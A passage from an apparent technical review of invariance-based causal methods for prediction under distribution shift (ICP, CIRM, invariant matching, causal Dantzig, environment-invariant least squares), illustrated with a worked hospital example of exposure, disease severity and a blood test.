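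A fourth hospital with v = 9 and s² = 1 solves this problem. The output is again {X1} whichever hospital the analyst leaves out, because the other three include at least two with different exposure. It is still {X1} if the mechanism of Y has shifted in any one of the four. The relaxation therefore requires enough varied environments to identify the causes even after dropping V of them.

The relaxation helps find causes but does not help predict severity in a hospital like D, where even the correct set of causes leads to a poor predictor.

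### When the causal predictor is the worse one

Consider two predictors that an analyst fitted in hospital A and now uses unchanged in hospital D. Predicting from X1 alone misses by U + m. The average (X1 + X2)/2 misses by (U + m − W)/2. The expected squared errors are

X1 alone: 1 + m² = 5

(X1 + X2)/2: 0.5 + m²/4 = 1.5

The causal predictor is worse for every value of m, and its disadvantage grows with the size of the shift. The new strain raises severity without changing exposure, so a prediction from exposure misses the whole change. The blood reading depends on severity, so it rises by 2 as well. This raises the average of the two features by 1 and leaves only half of the shift as error. The reading alone, used as the prediction, differs from severity only by W, so its error is 1 for any m.

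Chen and Bühlmann (2020), in *Domain adaptation under structural causal models*, give an example with a larger gap. Y has two effects among the features and no observed causes, so their causal predictor is zero. The mean of Y is 1 in training and −1 at deployment. The causal predictor has an expected squared error of 1.2 at deployment, compared with 0.2 for a regression fitted to the training data and 0.04 for the best linear predictor.

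Closing the remaining gap requires information about the deployment environment, usually from unlabelled data. In this case, those are the exposures and blood readings of patients in hospital D whose severity nobody has measured. Such data can show that something has changed without showing what. In another example from Chen and Bühlmann, the only feature is X = 2Y + noise, and its mean at deployment is 3. Y may have shifted by 1.5, X may have shifted directly by 3, or both may have shifted directly by 1. All three explanations imply the same distribution of X but different predictions of Y, so unlabelled data cannot be used to tell them apart. Methods for this problem therefore assume that some relation other than the mechanism of Y stays fixed, usually one between Y and its effects.

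### Conditionally invariant components

Domain invariant projection (DIP), a popular approach to domain adaptation, uses combinations of features that have the same distribution in training and deployment. It fails when Y has shifted. In its simplest linear form, DIP requires the average prediction to be the same in both environments. The mean of X2 has risen by 2 in hospital D, so DIP gives X2 a weight of zero and predicts from exposure alone, with an error of 5.

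Chen and Bühlmann instead assume, following earlier work, that some combination of the features has the same distribution given Y in every environment, including the deployment environment. Such a combination is called a conditionally invariant component. Label shift is the special case where this holds for all the features jointly. However, Chen and Bühlmann's main theory covers only anticausal problems with linear equations, where interventions change only means.

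An example without exposure shows how they use it. Severity Y has two effects, the blood tests R1 := Y + W1 and R2 := Y + W2. In training, Y has mean 0, and Y and both noise terms have variance 1. R2's calibration differs between the training hospitals, but R1's never changes.

The conditional invariance penalty (CIP) fits a regression to all the training hospitals but allows only combinations whose mean given Y is the same in all of them. Here it has to drop R2, and it predicts R1/2. Conditional invariant residual matching (CIRM), the new method in the paper, tries to recover the features that CIP gives up:

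1. It uses the CIP prediction as a stand-in for Y.
2. From each feature it subtracts the part that moves with this stand-in. For R1 nothing is left, and for R2 the remainder is R2 − R1.
3. It fits a regression in one training hospital, allowing only combinations for which the average remainder is the same there and in the deployment environment.

A shift in Y raises R1 and R2 equally and leaves R2 − R1 alone, so CIRM keeps both tests. A new calibration error in R2 changes the difference, and CIRM then drops R2. Suppose the hospital used in step 3 has a correctly calibrated R2, and mean severity at deployment is 2. The expected squared errors are:

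| Deployment hospital | Regression from one training hospital | DIP | CIP | CIRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both tests unchanged | 0.78 | 5 | 1.5 | 0.78 |
| R2 reads 3 too low | 3.11 | 4.36 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

CIRM equals the better of regression and CIP in both rows, but it is still far from the best possible error of 0.33. Its prediction remains pulled toward the average severity in training. Write σ² for the variance of Y's noise, Δ for the shift in Y, and k for the amount of information about Y in the features that CIRM can use (k = 2 in the top row, 1 in the bottom row). The error formula of Chen and Bühlmann then becomes

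σ²/(1 + k) + Δ²/(1 + k)²

DIP's error includes the full Δ² instead of the last term. Under their assumptions, the error of any method must depend on Δ to some extent, because an invariant combination of features need not contain any information about Y. When more is known, this dependence can be removed by methods they describe, which add a small error.

The theory also requires feature shifts at deployment to be combinations of shifts that occurred in training. A blood test calibrated the same way in every training hospital, but differently in the new one, would cause prediction errors in both CIP and CIRM.

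In simulations with 20 effect features, 14 training environments and an intervention on Y, a version of CIRM that averages over the training environments beat pooled regression in about 95 of 100 random models when ten of the features were never intervened on. When interventions could target all 20 features, so that the invariant components were missing, it won in only 64 of 100.

CIRM also won in only 64 of 100 models when the features included causes as well as effects of Y. It is not designed for that case, because matching averages makes no sense for a cause whose distribution has changed. Chen and Bühlmann suggest first regressing Y and its effects on the causes, then applying CIRM to the residuals. In the two-feature example, the residuals in hospital D are Y − X1 = U + m and X2 − X1 = U + m + W, and predicting the first from the second is a purely anticausal problem. With this correction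 CIRM won in 96 of 100 models, but the causes were known in the simulation. Chen and Bühlmann leave the general mixed problem open.

### The invariant matching property

Du and Xiang (2022), in *Learning Invariant Representations under General Interventions on the Response*, take up the mixed problem for linear models. They allow the coefficients in the equation for Y to change as well as its mean. In the two-feature example this means

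Y := aX1 + m + U

where a and m may differ between hospitals. A drug that halves the effect of exposure, for instance, makes a = 0.5. As long as U and W both have variance 1, the best predictor is

E[Y | X1, X2] = (aX1 + m + X2)/2

It depends on a and m, which nobody can estimate in the new hospital by regressing Y on X1, because Y is unmeasured there. But the regression of the blood reading on exposure contains the same two numbers:

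E[X2 | X1] = aX1 + m

Substituting this into the best predictor gives

E[Y | X1, X2] = ½ E[X2 | X1] + ½ X2

Both weights are one half in every hospital, even though the mechanism of Y differs between hospitals. Du and Xiang call such a relation an invariant matching property. In general, it expresses the best linear prediction of Y as a fixed linear combination of the features and one additional quantity, the best linear prediction of some feature from others. This quantity changes between environments, but it can be estimated from unlabelled data because it does not involve Y.

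An analyst would first regress X2 on X1 separately in each training hospital, then pool the data and regress Y on X1, X2 and the fitted values of X2 to find the fixed weights. In the new hospital, the analyst repeats only the regression of X2 on X1 and applies the fixed weights to X1, X2 and the new fitted values. For hospital D, the prediction is (X1 + 2 + X2)/2, which lowers the error from 1.5 to 0.5.

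Data from a single training hospital cannot determine the weights, because the fitted values of X2 there are a linear function of X1, so different pairs of weights give the same predictions. Du and Xiang prove that two training environments suffice if the regression of X2 on X1 differs between them. In the two-feature example with an unchanged instrument, this requires the mechanism of Y to differ, which is the same variation that prevents ICP from identifying any causal predictors.

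The choice of the predicted feature matters too. The slope for predicting exposure from the blood reading is av/(a²v + 2), and no fixed linear combination turns this prediction into the best predictor of Y for every a. Du and Xiang search for suitable combinations by testing whether the relation holds across the training environments. This search is even larger than ICP's, with about 143 million combinations for 15 features, so they suggest selecting features beforehand.

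Y must have at least one child to reveal a change in its mechanism. If interventions also act on the features, they must leave at least one child of Y alone, and that child must not be a descendant of a child they do change. In the two-feature example the only candidate is the blood reading, so everything depends on the instrument. Suppose severity has not changed at all in the new hospital, but the instrument reads 2 too high. The exposures and readings have exactly the same distribution as in hospital D, so the method makes the same adjustment:

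| Change in the new hospital | Error of X1 | Error of (X1 + X2)/2 | Error after matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity is 2 higher | 5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| The instrument reads 2 too high | 1 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

The method that adapts best to a change in Y does worst when the analyst has misjudged what changed. The fixed average of both features always ranks between the best and worst methods in this table. An analyst who cannot say whether the disease or the instrument is more likely to have changed may reasonably prefer the average, or pay to measure severity in a few patients.

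If the variance of U changes, the weight on X2 changes too. A matching relation can still hold for the prediction of Y from its parents alone.

### Environment-label separation

With a categorical Y, the conditional expectation becomes a set of class probabilities, and the linear relation no longer applies directly. Goddard and Xiang (2026), in *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models*, extend the idea to classification. They call a conditional distribution environment-label separable if it has the form

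Pᵉ(Y = y | X = x) = ρ_y(x, ψᵉ(x))

Here ρ_y is the same function in every environment, so the analyst can learn it from labelled training data. The function ψᵉ may change between environments but does not involve the label, so the analyst can estimate it from unlabelled deployment data. The whole conditional distribution of Y may change as long as these two conditions hold.

An invariant child of Y makes the separation possible. Let Y be 1 for infected patients and 2 for uninfected ones, and let x stand for the patient's exposure. Write g₁(x) and g₂(x) for the mean blood reading among infected and uninfected patients with exposure x. These two means stay the same if the mechanism of the reading does. If p(x) is the share of infected patients at exposure x in the new hospital, the mean reading at that exposure is

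E[reading | x] = g₁(x) p(x) + g₂(x) (1 − p(x))

Solving for the unknown share gives

p(x) = (E[reading | x] − g₂(x)) / (g₁(x) − g₂(x))

Suppose that, at a certain exposure, the mean reading in the training data is 3 for infected and 1 for uninfected patients. If unlabelled patients with this exposure in the new hospital have a mean reading of 2.5, then

P(Y = 1 | x) = (2.5 − 1)/(3 − 1) = 0.75

The classifier would label these patients infected, whatever their infection rate was in the training hospitals. The calculation resembles the one that recovered a new prevalence from the share of positive tests under label shift, but it is done separately at each value of x. It therefore allows for any change in the relation between exposure and infection, such as one caused by a vaccine that protects only lightly exposed people.

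This construction uses the whole group's blood readings to learn how exposure now relates to infection, then classifies each patient from exposure alone. It therefore relearns the causal predictor without labels. Du and Xiang's method also uses the patient's own blood reading to make the classification.

The features in x must include all other parents of the child and no descendants of Y. For example, if age also affects the reading, x must include age, or g₁ and g₂ would change with the patients' ages. A hidden cause of Y is a problem only if it also affects the child directly.

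The two means must also be far apart. With means of 3 and 1, an error of 0.1 in the estimated mean reading changes the probability by 0.05. With means of 3 and 2.8, the same error changes it by 0.5. A change in the instrument has the same effect as an estimation error. If the means are 3 and 1 and the new instrument reads 0.3 too high, the group with a true probability of 0.75 appears to have one of 0.9. Some failures are visible, since a mean reading of 3.2 would imply a probability of 1.1, but most would produce plausible probabilities.

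For L classes, the same argument gives a system of linear equations that needs L − 1 invariant children to have a unique solution. Three levels of severity, for instance, require two suitable blood tests. If only one is available, Goddard and Xiang assume that the class probabilities follow a logistic model and choose the parameters that best reproduce the unlabelled means. This gives a unique answer in many cases, but the answer also depends on the logistic model.

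The analyst rarely knows which features are invariant children, so the algorithm tries different sets of candidate children, each paired with a set of conditioning features. It scores each pair by its estimated error at deployment plus a penalty for differences in the children's mean residuals between the training environments. The penalty can detect a change in a child's mechanism between those environments, but not one that first occurs at deployment. The number of pairs grows exponentially with the number of features, as in ICP.

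### Experiments with a changing label mechanism

Goddard and Xiang tested their method on simulated data in which the mechanism of Y changed sharply. Each model had one to five parents of Y. The means of the parents lay between 1 and 2 in training and between −2 and −1 at deployment. They drew the logistic coefficients linking the parents to Y from the range 1 to 2 in training and −4 to 0 at deployment. The equations for the children of Y stayed the same.

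With two classes and one child, the method reached an average accuracy of about 95%, whether it used linear regressions or small neural networks to estimate the means. An ordinary neural network reached about 45%. Stabilized regression, which selects invariant feature sets that predict well, reached about 50% because it seldom accepted any feature set and so could do no better than guess. The theory predicts these rejections when the environment acts on Y. With two to six classes and as many children as classes, the new method again did better than the alternatives, which also included ICP and logistic regression. When only one child was available, it lost some accuracy but still did better than they did.

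The other experiment used a light tunnel, a tabletop device in which light from a colored lamp passes through two polarizers to a set of sensors. The causal relations are known from its physics. Y was the brightness of the lamp's green component, divided into three levels. The three environments restricted this brightness to a low, medium or high range and did not change the mechanisms of its children. Each environment served once as the deployment environment, while the other two provided the training data. Goddard and Xiang drew 750 of the 1,000 cases per environment and repeated this 1,000 times.

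The neural network version of the method was more accurate than every alternative in all three arrangements. Logistic regression and the ordinary neural network averaged up to 50% accuracy when the deployment environment was the low or high range, and 25% when it was the medium range. Random guessing among three levels would be right a third of the time.

These results show that unlabelled deployment data can compensate for a change in the mechanism of Y when Y has a suitable child. They are weaker evidence of how the method compares with other ways of using such data, because none of the alternatives tested used the unlabelled deployment features. Neither CIRM nor the Bayes correction for label shift was tested. The Bayes correction would have been a natural comparison in the light tunnel, where the experimenters set the lamp's brightness and changed only how often each value occurred, which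 is close to label shift. The simulations did include the harder case, where the relation between Y and its parents changes, but the children followed fixed linear equations. Goddard and Xiang leave children whose mechanisms drift slightly, for example through measurement error, to future work.

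## Weaker assumptions: fixed conditional means and fixed moments

Some changes in the mechanism of Y do not change the best predictor. Suppose hospital F has the same exposure mix and instrument as hospital A but treats its patients less uniformly, so that the noise U in Y := X1 + U has variance 4 instead of 1. The fixed-mechanism assumption is then false, but the mean severity at exposure x is still x. Under squared error, X1 therefore remains the best predictor from exposure, although its expected error rises from 1 to 4. An analyst who needs only this predictor can use a weaker assumption than ICP's.

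### Definitions and how they relate

Take any two environments e and f.

- Distributional invariance of a feature set S means that P(Yᵉ | X_Sᵉ = x) = P(Yᶠ | X_Sᶠ = x) for every x that occurs in both.
- Mean invariance of S means that E[Yᵉ | X_Sᵉ = x] = E[Yᶠ | X_Sᶠ = x] for every such x.
- Inner-product invariance is a property of a coefficient vector β. It means that E[X_kᵉ(Yᵉ − Xᵉβ)] = E[X_kᶠ(Yᶠ − Xᶠβ)] for every feature k, including those with a coefficient of zero. The definition comes from Rothenhäusler, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2017), in *Causal Dantzig*.

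Distributional invariance implies mean invariance whenever the means exist, because

E[Y | X_S = x] = ∫ y dP(y | X_S = x)

and equal distributions on the right give equal means on the left. Hospitals A and F show that the converse is false, since {X1} has mean invariance there but not distributional invariance.

For a binary Y coded 0 and 1, fixing the conditional mean also fixes the conditional distribution, because the mean is P(Y = 1 | x) and the only other probability is one minus that. The variance is p(1 − p), where p is the conditional mean, so it can't change unless the mean does. With three severity levels coded 0, 1 and 2, the distribution can change while the mean stays the same. For example, the mean is 1 both in a group where everyone has level 1 and in a group split evenly between levels 0 and 2.

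Some work assumes more than a fixed conditional mean but less than a fixed conditional distribution. Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, require the conditional mean to be the same in all environments and the conditional variance to be a single constant. Hospital F violates the variance condition. Tang and Liu (2024), in *CRIC*, call mean invariance the minimal requirement of invariant learning. This is correct for methods whose best predictor is a conditional expectation, but a weaker assumption can be enough for a method restricted to linear predictors.

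Fan, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Environment Invariant Linear Least Squares*, derive such a weaker condition. The conditional mean of Y given S equals a linear function X_Sβ exactly when the residual Y − X_Sβ is uncorrelated with every function of the features in S. Fan and colleagues keep only the linear functions, which leaves

E[(Y − X_Sβ) X_j] = 0 for every feature j in S

This equation holds if and only if β gives the best linear predictor from S. They call S linear least squares invariant if the same β solves it in every environment. Mean invariance implies this condition when the conditional mean is linear, but the condition does not imply mean invariance. For example, let X be standard normal, with Y := X + noise in the first environment and Y := X + (X² − 1) + noise in the second. The added term has mean zero and is uncorrelated with X, so the best linear predictor is the same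 in both environments, although the conditional mean is curved in the second. Fan and colleagues suggest also checking the residual against a nonlinear function such as X². That check would reveal the difference here, because the average product of X² and the residual is 0 in the first environment and 2 in the second.

Inner-product invariance doesn't fit into this order, because it also involves features outside S. Mean invariance of {X1} makes the average product of X1 and the residual zero, but it does not restrict the average product of X2 and the residual. In the two-feature example, the residual of the causal predictor is U, and E[X2·U] = Var(U), which is 1 in hospital A and 4 in hospital F. Even distributional invariance does not guarantee inner-product invariance. If the instrument breaks and shows 0 for everyone, the mechanism of severity is unchanged, but E[X2·U] falls to 0.

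The table shows which properties still hold after a change from hospital A. The columns refer to the true cause {X1} and its true coefficient vector (1, 0).

| Change | Distribution | Mean | Inner products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure varies more | fixed | fixed | fixed |
| The instrument is noisier | fixed | fixed | fixed |
| The instrument shows 0 for everyone | fixed | fixed | changed |
| The noise in severity has variance 4 | changed | fixed | changed |
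| Severity is 2 higher at every exposure | changed | changed | changed |
| Exposure varies more, and exposure and severity have a hidden common cause | changed | changed | fixed |

In the last row, the hidden cause is present in both hospitals. Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues (2026) likewise warn in *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* that a fixed conditional mean does not make the residual uncorrelated with all features. Effects of Y and stand-ins for hidden variables can still be correlated with the residual.

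### ICP with a weaker null hypothesis

An analyst could run ICP with a test of mean invariance instead of distributional invariance. The coverage proof needs only a valid test of a hypothesis that is true for the parents of Y. The guarantee would then also apply to hospital F, where distributional invariance is false for {X1}.

Weakening the assumption reduces power. Every set that satisfies the stronger hypothesis also satisfies the weaker one, and usually other sets do too, so the intersection of the accepted sets can only stay the same or shrink. For example, hospitals A and B differ in how much exposure varies (v = 1 and v = 4). Ordinary ICP rejects the empty set because the variance of severity differs between them. But mean severity is 0 in both, so the empty set has mean invariance, and the output is empty.

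There is one exception. If the stronger hypothesis is false for every set, ordinary ICP returns the empty set. A weaker hypothesis can then turn an empty output into a correct one. Suppose hospital G is like hospital F, with noise of variance 4 in severity, but its patients have a mean exposure of 1 instead of 0. With unlimited data the two versions of ICP give these results:

| Hospitals | Sets with distributional invariance | Output | Sets with mean invariance | Output |
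|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | {X1}, {X1, X2} | {X1} | the empty set, {X1}, {X1, X2} | empty |
| A and F | none | empty | the empty set, {X1} | empty |
| A and G | none | empty | {X1} | {X1} |

The set {X1, X2} fails in the last two rows because the best weights on exposure and the blood reading change from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.2, 0.8). When severity itself is noisier, exposure predicts it less accurately, so the blood reading should get more weight. The conditional mean of Y can therefore be invariant given its parents but change given a larger set that includes an effect of Y.

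ICP's working test checks whether the regression coefficients and residual variances are equal across environments. This working hypothesis is generally weaker than ICP's full linear hypothesis. The two are equivalent if all variables are jointly normal in each environment, because the coefficients, intercept and residual variance then determine the whole distribution of Y given S. In general, neither the working hypothesis nor mean invariance implies the other. For {X1} in hospitals A and F, the conditional mean is fixed, but the working hypothesis is false because the variance changes. In the example of the line and the curve, the conditional means differ but the coefficients are the same, and the residual variances would be too if the noise around the curve were suitably smaller.

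Peters and colleagues give an example in which the weaker working test misses a cause. In a concrete version, exposure X is the only feature, and severity is Y := X + noise, where the noise has variance 1. In one hospital, exposure is normal with variance 1. In another, half the patients have an exposure of exactly 0, and the rest have normal exposures with variance 2. Exposure therefore has variance 1 and severity has variance 2 in both hospitals, so the working test accepts the empty set. With enough data, a test of the whole distribution would reject the empty set and identify exposure as a cause, because severity in the second hospital is a mixture of a narrow and a wide normal distribution.

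### Residuals when a common cause is hidden

The assumptions so far all concern Y given some features, and a hidden common cause can make each of them false for the true parents. Let H be frailty, which nobody records and which raises both exposure and severity:

X := H + Z, Y := X + H + ε

H, Z and ε are independent with mean zero, and H and ε have variance 1. Z is the part of exposure that does not depend on frailty. Its variance is 1 in one hospital and 3 in another. One extra unit of exposure raises severity by 1, but the regression slope also picks up frailty:

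E[XY]/E[X²] = 1 + Var(H)/(Var(H) + Var(Z))

This is 1.5 in the hospital with less varied exposure and 1.25 in the other. ICP therefore rejects {X}. It also rejects the empty set, because the variance of severity differs between the hospitals, so it finds nothing.

Peters and colleagues propose a variant for such cases. It accepts S if some coefficient vector γ, zero outside S, gives the residual Y − Xγ the same distribution in every environment. The residual no longer has to be independent of the features. In the example, the residual for a slope b is

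Y − bX = (2 − b)H + (1 − b)Z + ε

Only Z differs between the hospitals, so the residual has the same distribution in both if and only if b = 1. The variant accepts {X} with the true slope, rejects the empty set, and returns X.

The coverage proof for ICP with hidden variables resembles the one for ordinary ICP. Peters and colleagues assume that Y equals a linear function of its causes plus some function of the hidden variables H and the noise ε, and that the environment label is independent of both H and ε. At the true coefficients, the residual equals that function of H and ε, so its distribution is the same in every environment, and a valid test accepts the parents with probability at least 1 − α. Because the features may depend on Y, the proof also allows feedback, which ordinary ICP does not.

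Finding γ is the hard part because regression no longer gives the right coefficients, as the slopes of 1.5 and 1.25 show. Peters and colleagues mention testing a grid of candidate vectors, but the size of the grid grows exponentially with the number of features.

For linear models with independent additive noise, equal residual distributions are a weaker requirement than distributional invariance. In other models, the residual distributions can differ even when distributional invariance holds. For example, if severity varies more among heavily exposed patients, a change in the distribution of exposure changes the overall distribution of the residuals even though P(Y | X1) is fixed.

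### The causal Dantzig

Rothenhäusler and colleagues avoid the search over coefficients by restricting how environments may differ. Their estimator, the causal Dantzig, takes its name from the Dantzig selector, an existing method for regression with many features. In the frailty example it needs only two averages from each hospital:

| | Var(Z) = 1 | Var(Z) = 3 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| E[X²] | 2 | 4 | 2 |
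| E[XY] | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| E[XY]/E[X²] | 1.5 | 1.25 | 2/2 = 1 |

Neither regression slope is right, but the ratio of the differences is the true slope. In both hospitals, E[XY] = 1·E[X²] + E[XH], and the bias term E[XH] equals Var(H) = 1, so subtracting one hospital's equation from the other's removes it.

With several features, let G be the difference between two environments in the matrix of averages E[X_jX_k], and let z be the difference in the vector of averages E[X_jY]. Inner-product invariance under β means that z = Gβ. If G is invertible, the estimate is

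β = G⁻¹z

This is the least-squares formula with differences in place of the averages themselves. It requires one matrix calculation and no search through feature sets.

Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that inner-product invariance holds for the causal coefficients under these conditions:

- All equations are linear, with the same coefficients in every environment.
- The environments differ only by random or constant terms added to the equations of the features, and these terms are uncorrelated with the original noise.
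- Nothing is added to the equation for Y.

The noise terms of different variables may be correlated, which allows hidden common causes, and the graph may contain cycles. In the earlier example of patients who stay at home as they become ill, the regression slope was 0.4 in one environment and 0.82 in the other. Both E[X1²] and E[X1Y] differ by 12/9 between those environments, so the causal Dantzig recovers the true slope of 1.

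The method also works with some measurement error. Suppose Y = 2X + noise, but the hospital records exposure X with an error of variance 1. If the variance of true exposure is 1 in one hospital and 3 in another, the regression slopes on recorded exposure are 1 and 1.5. Between the hospitals, the average product of recorded exposure and Y differs by 4, and the average square of recorded exposure differs by 2. The ratio of these differences is the true effect, 2. The error in the features must have the same distribution everywhere, but the error in recording Y may change. The regression slope is still suitable for predicting Y from recorded exposure within one hospital.

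Economists usually handle hidden common causes with an instrumental variable, which affects Y only through X. With two environments, the standard estimate is the difference in mean Y divided by the difference in mean X. In the frailty example both differences are zero, so the estimate is undefined. If the environment shifts the mean of X, both this method and the causal Dantzig work. An instrumental-variable analysis needs at least as many instruments as features that share hidden causes with Y, whereas two environments can be enough for the causal Dantzig, however many features there are. Rothenhäusler and colleagues simulated a case with three features, a hidden common cause and 1,000 observations in each of two environments. The true coefficients were 0, 1 and 0, and the estimates were −0.04, 1.00 and 0.03.

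The data determine the coefficients only if every feature receives an added term in at least one environment. Hospitals A and C, for example, differ only in the noise of the instrument, so the equations give the blood reading a coefficient of 0 and leave the coefficient of exposure undetermined. Rothenhäusler and colleagues show that any solution is still useful for prediction, because its residuals have the same distribution in all environments if one environment has no interventions and the interventions in the others meet a rank condition. The same holds in new environments, however large the added terms, as long as they act only on features that received added terms in training. In the hospital example, the predictor bX1 has the same errors for any given b, whatever instrument a hospital buys.

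If the environments hardly differ, the method divides by a small and noisy number, so the estimates become unstable. For cases where the interventions are weak or there are more features than observations, Rothenhäusler and colleagues offer a version that favors vectors with few nonzero coefficients.

### When inner products mislead

The condition on the form of the interventions matters more here than it does for ICP. If Var(H) rises to 2 in the hospital where Var(Z) = 3, the bias terms no longer cancel and the ratio is 4/3 instead of 1. Rothenhäusler and colleagues describe the crucial assumption as constant confounding. A hidden cause may have a strong effect, but its contribution to the inner products must not vary.

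A broken instrument also causes an error, even though no one has intervened on severity. Comparing hospital A with a hospital where the blood reading is 0 for everyone gives the coefficients (2, 0) instead of the correct (1, 0). This happens because a do-intervention removes the arrow from severity to the reading, rather than adding a term to the reading's equation. ICP's fixed-mechanism assumption allows such a change.

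The most serious failure comes from a change in the noise of Y. Consider two possible hospitals, both with more varied exposure (v = 4) than hospital A. The instrument's noise has variance 4 in one, and the noise in severity has variance 4 in the other.

| Second hospital | G | z | Estimated coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisier instrument | rows (3, 3) and (3, 6) | (3, 3) | (1, 0) |
| Noisier severity | rows (3, 3) and (3, 6) | (3, 6) | (0, 1) |

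When severity is noisier, the method attributes everything to the blood reading, which is an effect of Y. The residual Y − X2 is then −W, the instrument's noise, which is the same in both hospitals. The hidden-variable variant of ICP, which compares residual distributions, also returns the reading as the only cause, because no other coefficient vector gives equal residual distributions. Ordinary ICP rejects every feature set and returns nothing. It rejects {X2} because the regression slope on the reading changes. The hidden-variable variant omits this check to protect against hidden common causes, which leaves it with less protection against interventions on Y.

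### Choosing the best-fitting invariant set

Fan and colleagues return to mean invariance and address ICP's low power. Their method, environment-invariant least squares, does not intersect the accepted sets but looks for one invariant set that predicts well. It minimizes

Σₑ E[(Yᵉ − Xᵉβ)²] + γ · Σⱼ 1{βⱼ ≠ 0} · Σₑ (E[(Yᵉ − Xᵉβ)Xⱼᵉ])²

The left-hand sum is the ordinary squared error over all environments. The penalty is zero if, in every environment, the residual is uncorrelated with every feature that the predictor uses. An effect of Y may therefore remain correlated with the residual as long as its coefficient is zero. Inner-product invariance, by contrast, involves every feature but allows the products to be nonzero.

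For hospitals A and C, where ICP returned nothing, the method selects exposure with the correct coefficient. Predicting from exposure alone gives a total squared error of 2 over the two hospitals and no penalty. Pooled regression puts weights of 5/7 on exposure and 2/7 on the blood reading, which lowers the error to 1.43, but the reading is correlated with the residual in both hospitals and adds a penalty of 0.37γ. With γ = 5, pooled regression scores 3.27 and exposure alone scores 2, which is the minimum. The empty set also has no penalty, but its error is 4.

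The roles are reversed with hospitals A and B, which differ only in exposure. The weights (0.5, 0.5) are therefore the best linear predictor in both hospitals and incur no penalty. Their total error is 1, compared with 2 for exposure alone. Environment-invariant least squares selects both features, however large γ is, while ICP returns only the true cause.

Fan and colleagues exclude this outcome by requiring that every set containing a spurious feature have different best linear coefficients in at least two environments. A feature is spurious if, summed over the environments, its average product with the noise of Y is not zero. They describe this condition as close to the weakest possible for a method that uses only linear information, and as weaker than what ICP needs to recover the true coefficients. For recovering only the set of causes, either method's condition can be the weaker one,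 as hospitals A and B show. With too few environments, ICP usually returns an empty output, which serves as a warning, whereas environment-invariant least squares returns a definite answer that may include effects of Y.

The method does not need equal noise variances, so it can use hospital F. With A and F, the sets that satisfy the penalty are the empty set and {X1}, and {X1} predicts better. In general, two environments are enough if they meet the condition, and Fan and colleagues prove bounds on the estimation error in finite samples. A single environment is never enough, because for any coefficient vector that uses an extra feature, they construct a distribution that satisfies their assumptions and in which that vector gives the best prediction from all features.

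The penalty depends on which coefficients are zero, so the minimization is generally still a search over feature sets. Gu and colleagues' NP-hardness result concerns this kind of invariance. *Causality Pursuit from Heterogeneous Environments via Neural Adversarial Invariance Learning* starts from the same assumption that the residual has mean zero given the important features.

### Combining a fixed mean with fixed inner products

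Berarducci and colleagues study a family of linear predictors that runs from pooled regression to a generalized causal Dantzig. A tuning parameter sets how much weight the differences between two environments receive. The family has a prediction guarantee that requires no causal model, in the form of a bound on worst-case risk. The predictor at the far end has a causal meaning only under extra assumptions:

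1. The conditional mean of Y given its parents is the same linear function, with coefficients β, in every environment.
2. Inner-product invariance holds under β, so E[X(Y − Xβ)] is the same vector c in every environment.
3. The matrix G of differences in E[X_jX_k] is invertible.

The proof starts from assumption 2, under which E[XY] equals c plus the matrix of second moments times β in each environment. Subtracting one environment's equation from the other's removes c and leaves z = Gβ, and assumption 3 makes β the only solution. The algebra does not use assumption 1, which is needed to interpret β causally, as describing how the mean of Y depends on its parents.

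Berarducci and colleagues point out that assumption 1 is weaker than ICP's condition, because it lets the rest of the conditional distribution change. In practice, assumption 2 rules out many of these changes. If the features include an effect of Y, a change in the noise variance of Y usually changes an inner product, as it did for the blood reading in hospital F. Together, the two assumptions allow the most change beyond ICP's condition when none of the features is an effect of Y.

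Assumption 1 also excludes some cases that the causal Dantzig handles. In the frailty example, the conditional mean of severity has a slope of 1.5 or 1.25, while the causal slope is 1. Berarducci and colleagues extend their argument to models with hidden variables, but for the fixed conditional mean they also assume that the remaining noise of Y has mean zero given Y's parents. A hidden common cause of Y and one of its parents generally violates this assumption.

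In their simulations, an intervention on Y kept the predictors from recovering the true coefficients, which were 1 for a cause of Y and 0 for an effect. As the weight on the differences grew, the estimated coefficients approached (1, 0) when the shifts acted only on the features, but (0.44, −0.92) when one environment also added a random shift to Y. In one of these cases, Berarducci and colleagues also tried anchor regression, a related method that here required only the mean residual to be equal in the two environments. This requirement gives one equation for two unknown coefficients, so the method did not find the causal ones.

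### Which assumption serves which purpose

| Assumption | Point prediction | Calibrated uncertainty | Finding causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributional invariance | The best predictor from S stays the best, for any loss | Intervals given the features in S stay correct | ICP with its full hypothesis |
| Mean invariance | The best predictor from S under squared error stays the best | No guarantee unless Y is binary | ICP with a weaker hypothesis, at a cost in power |
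| Least-squares invariance | The best linear predictor from S stays the best | No guarantee | Environment-invariant least squares, if sets with spurious features vary |
| Equal residual distributions | The error is constant but not the smallest possible | Intervals are correct on average over all cases | ICP's variant for hidden variables |
| Inner-product invariance | The error is constant if all interventions are additive and spare Y | The same, under the same condition | The causal Dantzig |

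The choice of loss matters for point prediction because the best prediction under absolute error is the conditional median, which can move while the mean stays fixed. Suppose that, after a change in treatment, nine patients in ten end up 1 below the mean severity for their exposure and the tenth ends up 9 above it. The mean is unchanged, but if the noise was symmetric before, the median is now 1 lower. Ahuja and colleagues note a similar trade-off. An earlier result that assumed fixed conditional probabilities covers more loss functions than theirs, which assumes only fixed means and variances.

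A 95% prediction interval is calibrated if it contains the true value 95% of the time. The interval X1 ± 1.96 is calibrated in hospital A, but in hospital F it contains only 67% of severities, although it is centered on the best prediction. *Predictive posteriors under hidden confounding* (2025) notes that most research on distribution shift concerns point prediction, and cites only two studies of robust probabilistic prediction in the causality literature. In one of them, Henzi and co-authors penalize variation between environments in the score of the predicted distributions.

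Equal residual distributions give a weaker kind of calibration. In the frailty example, the residual at the true slope is H + ε, with variance 2, so the interval X ± 2.77 contains 95% of severities in both hospitals. But heavily exposed patients tend to be frail, so among patients with an exposure of 4, the same interval contains about 74% of severities in the hospital with less varied exposure and about 91% in the other. A hospital can use such an interval to plan its total number of beds, but the interval is unreliable for treating a heavily exposed patient.

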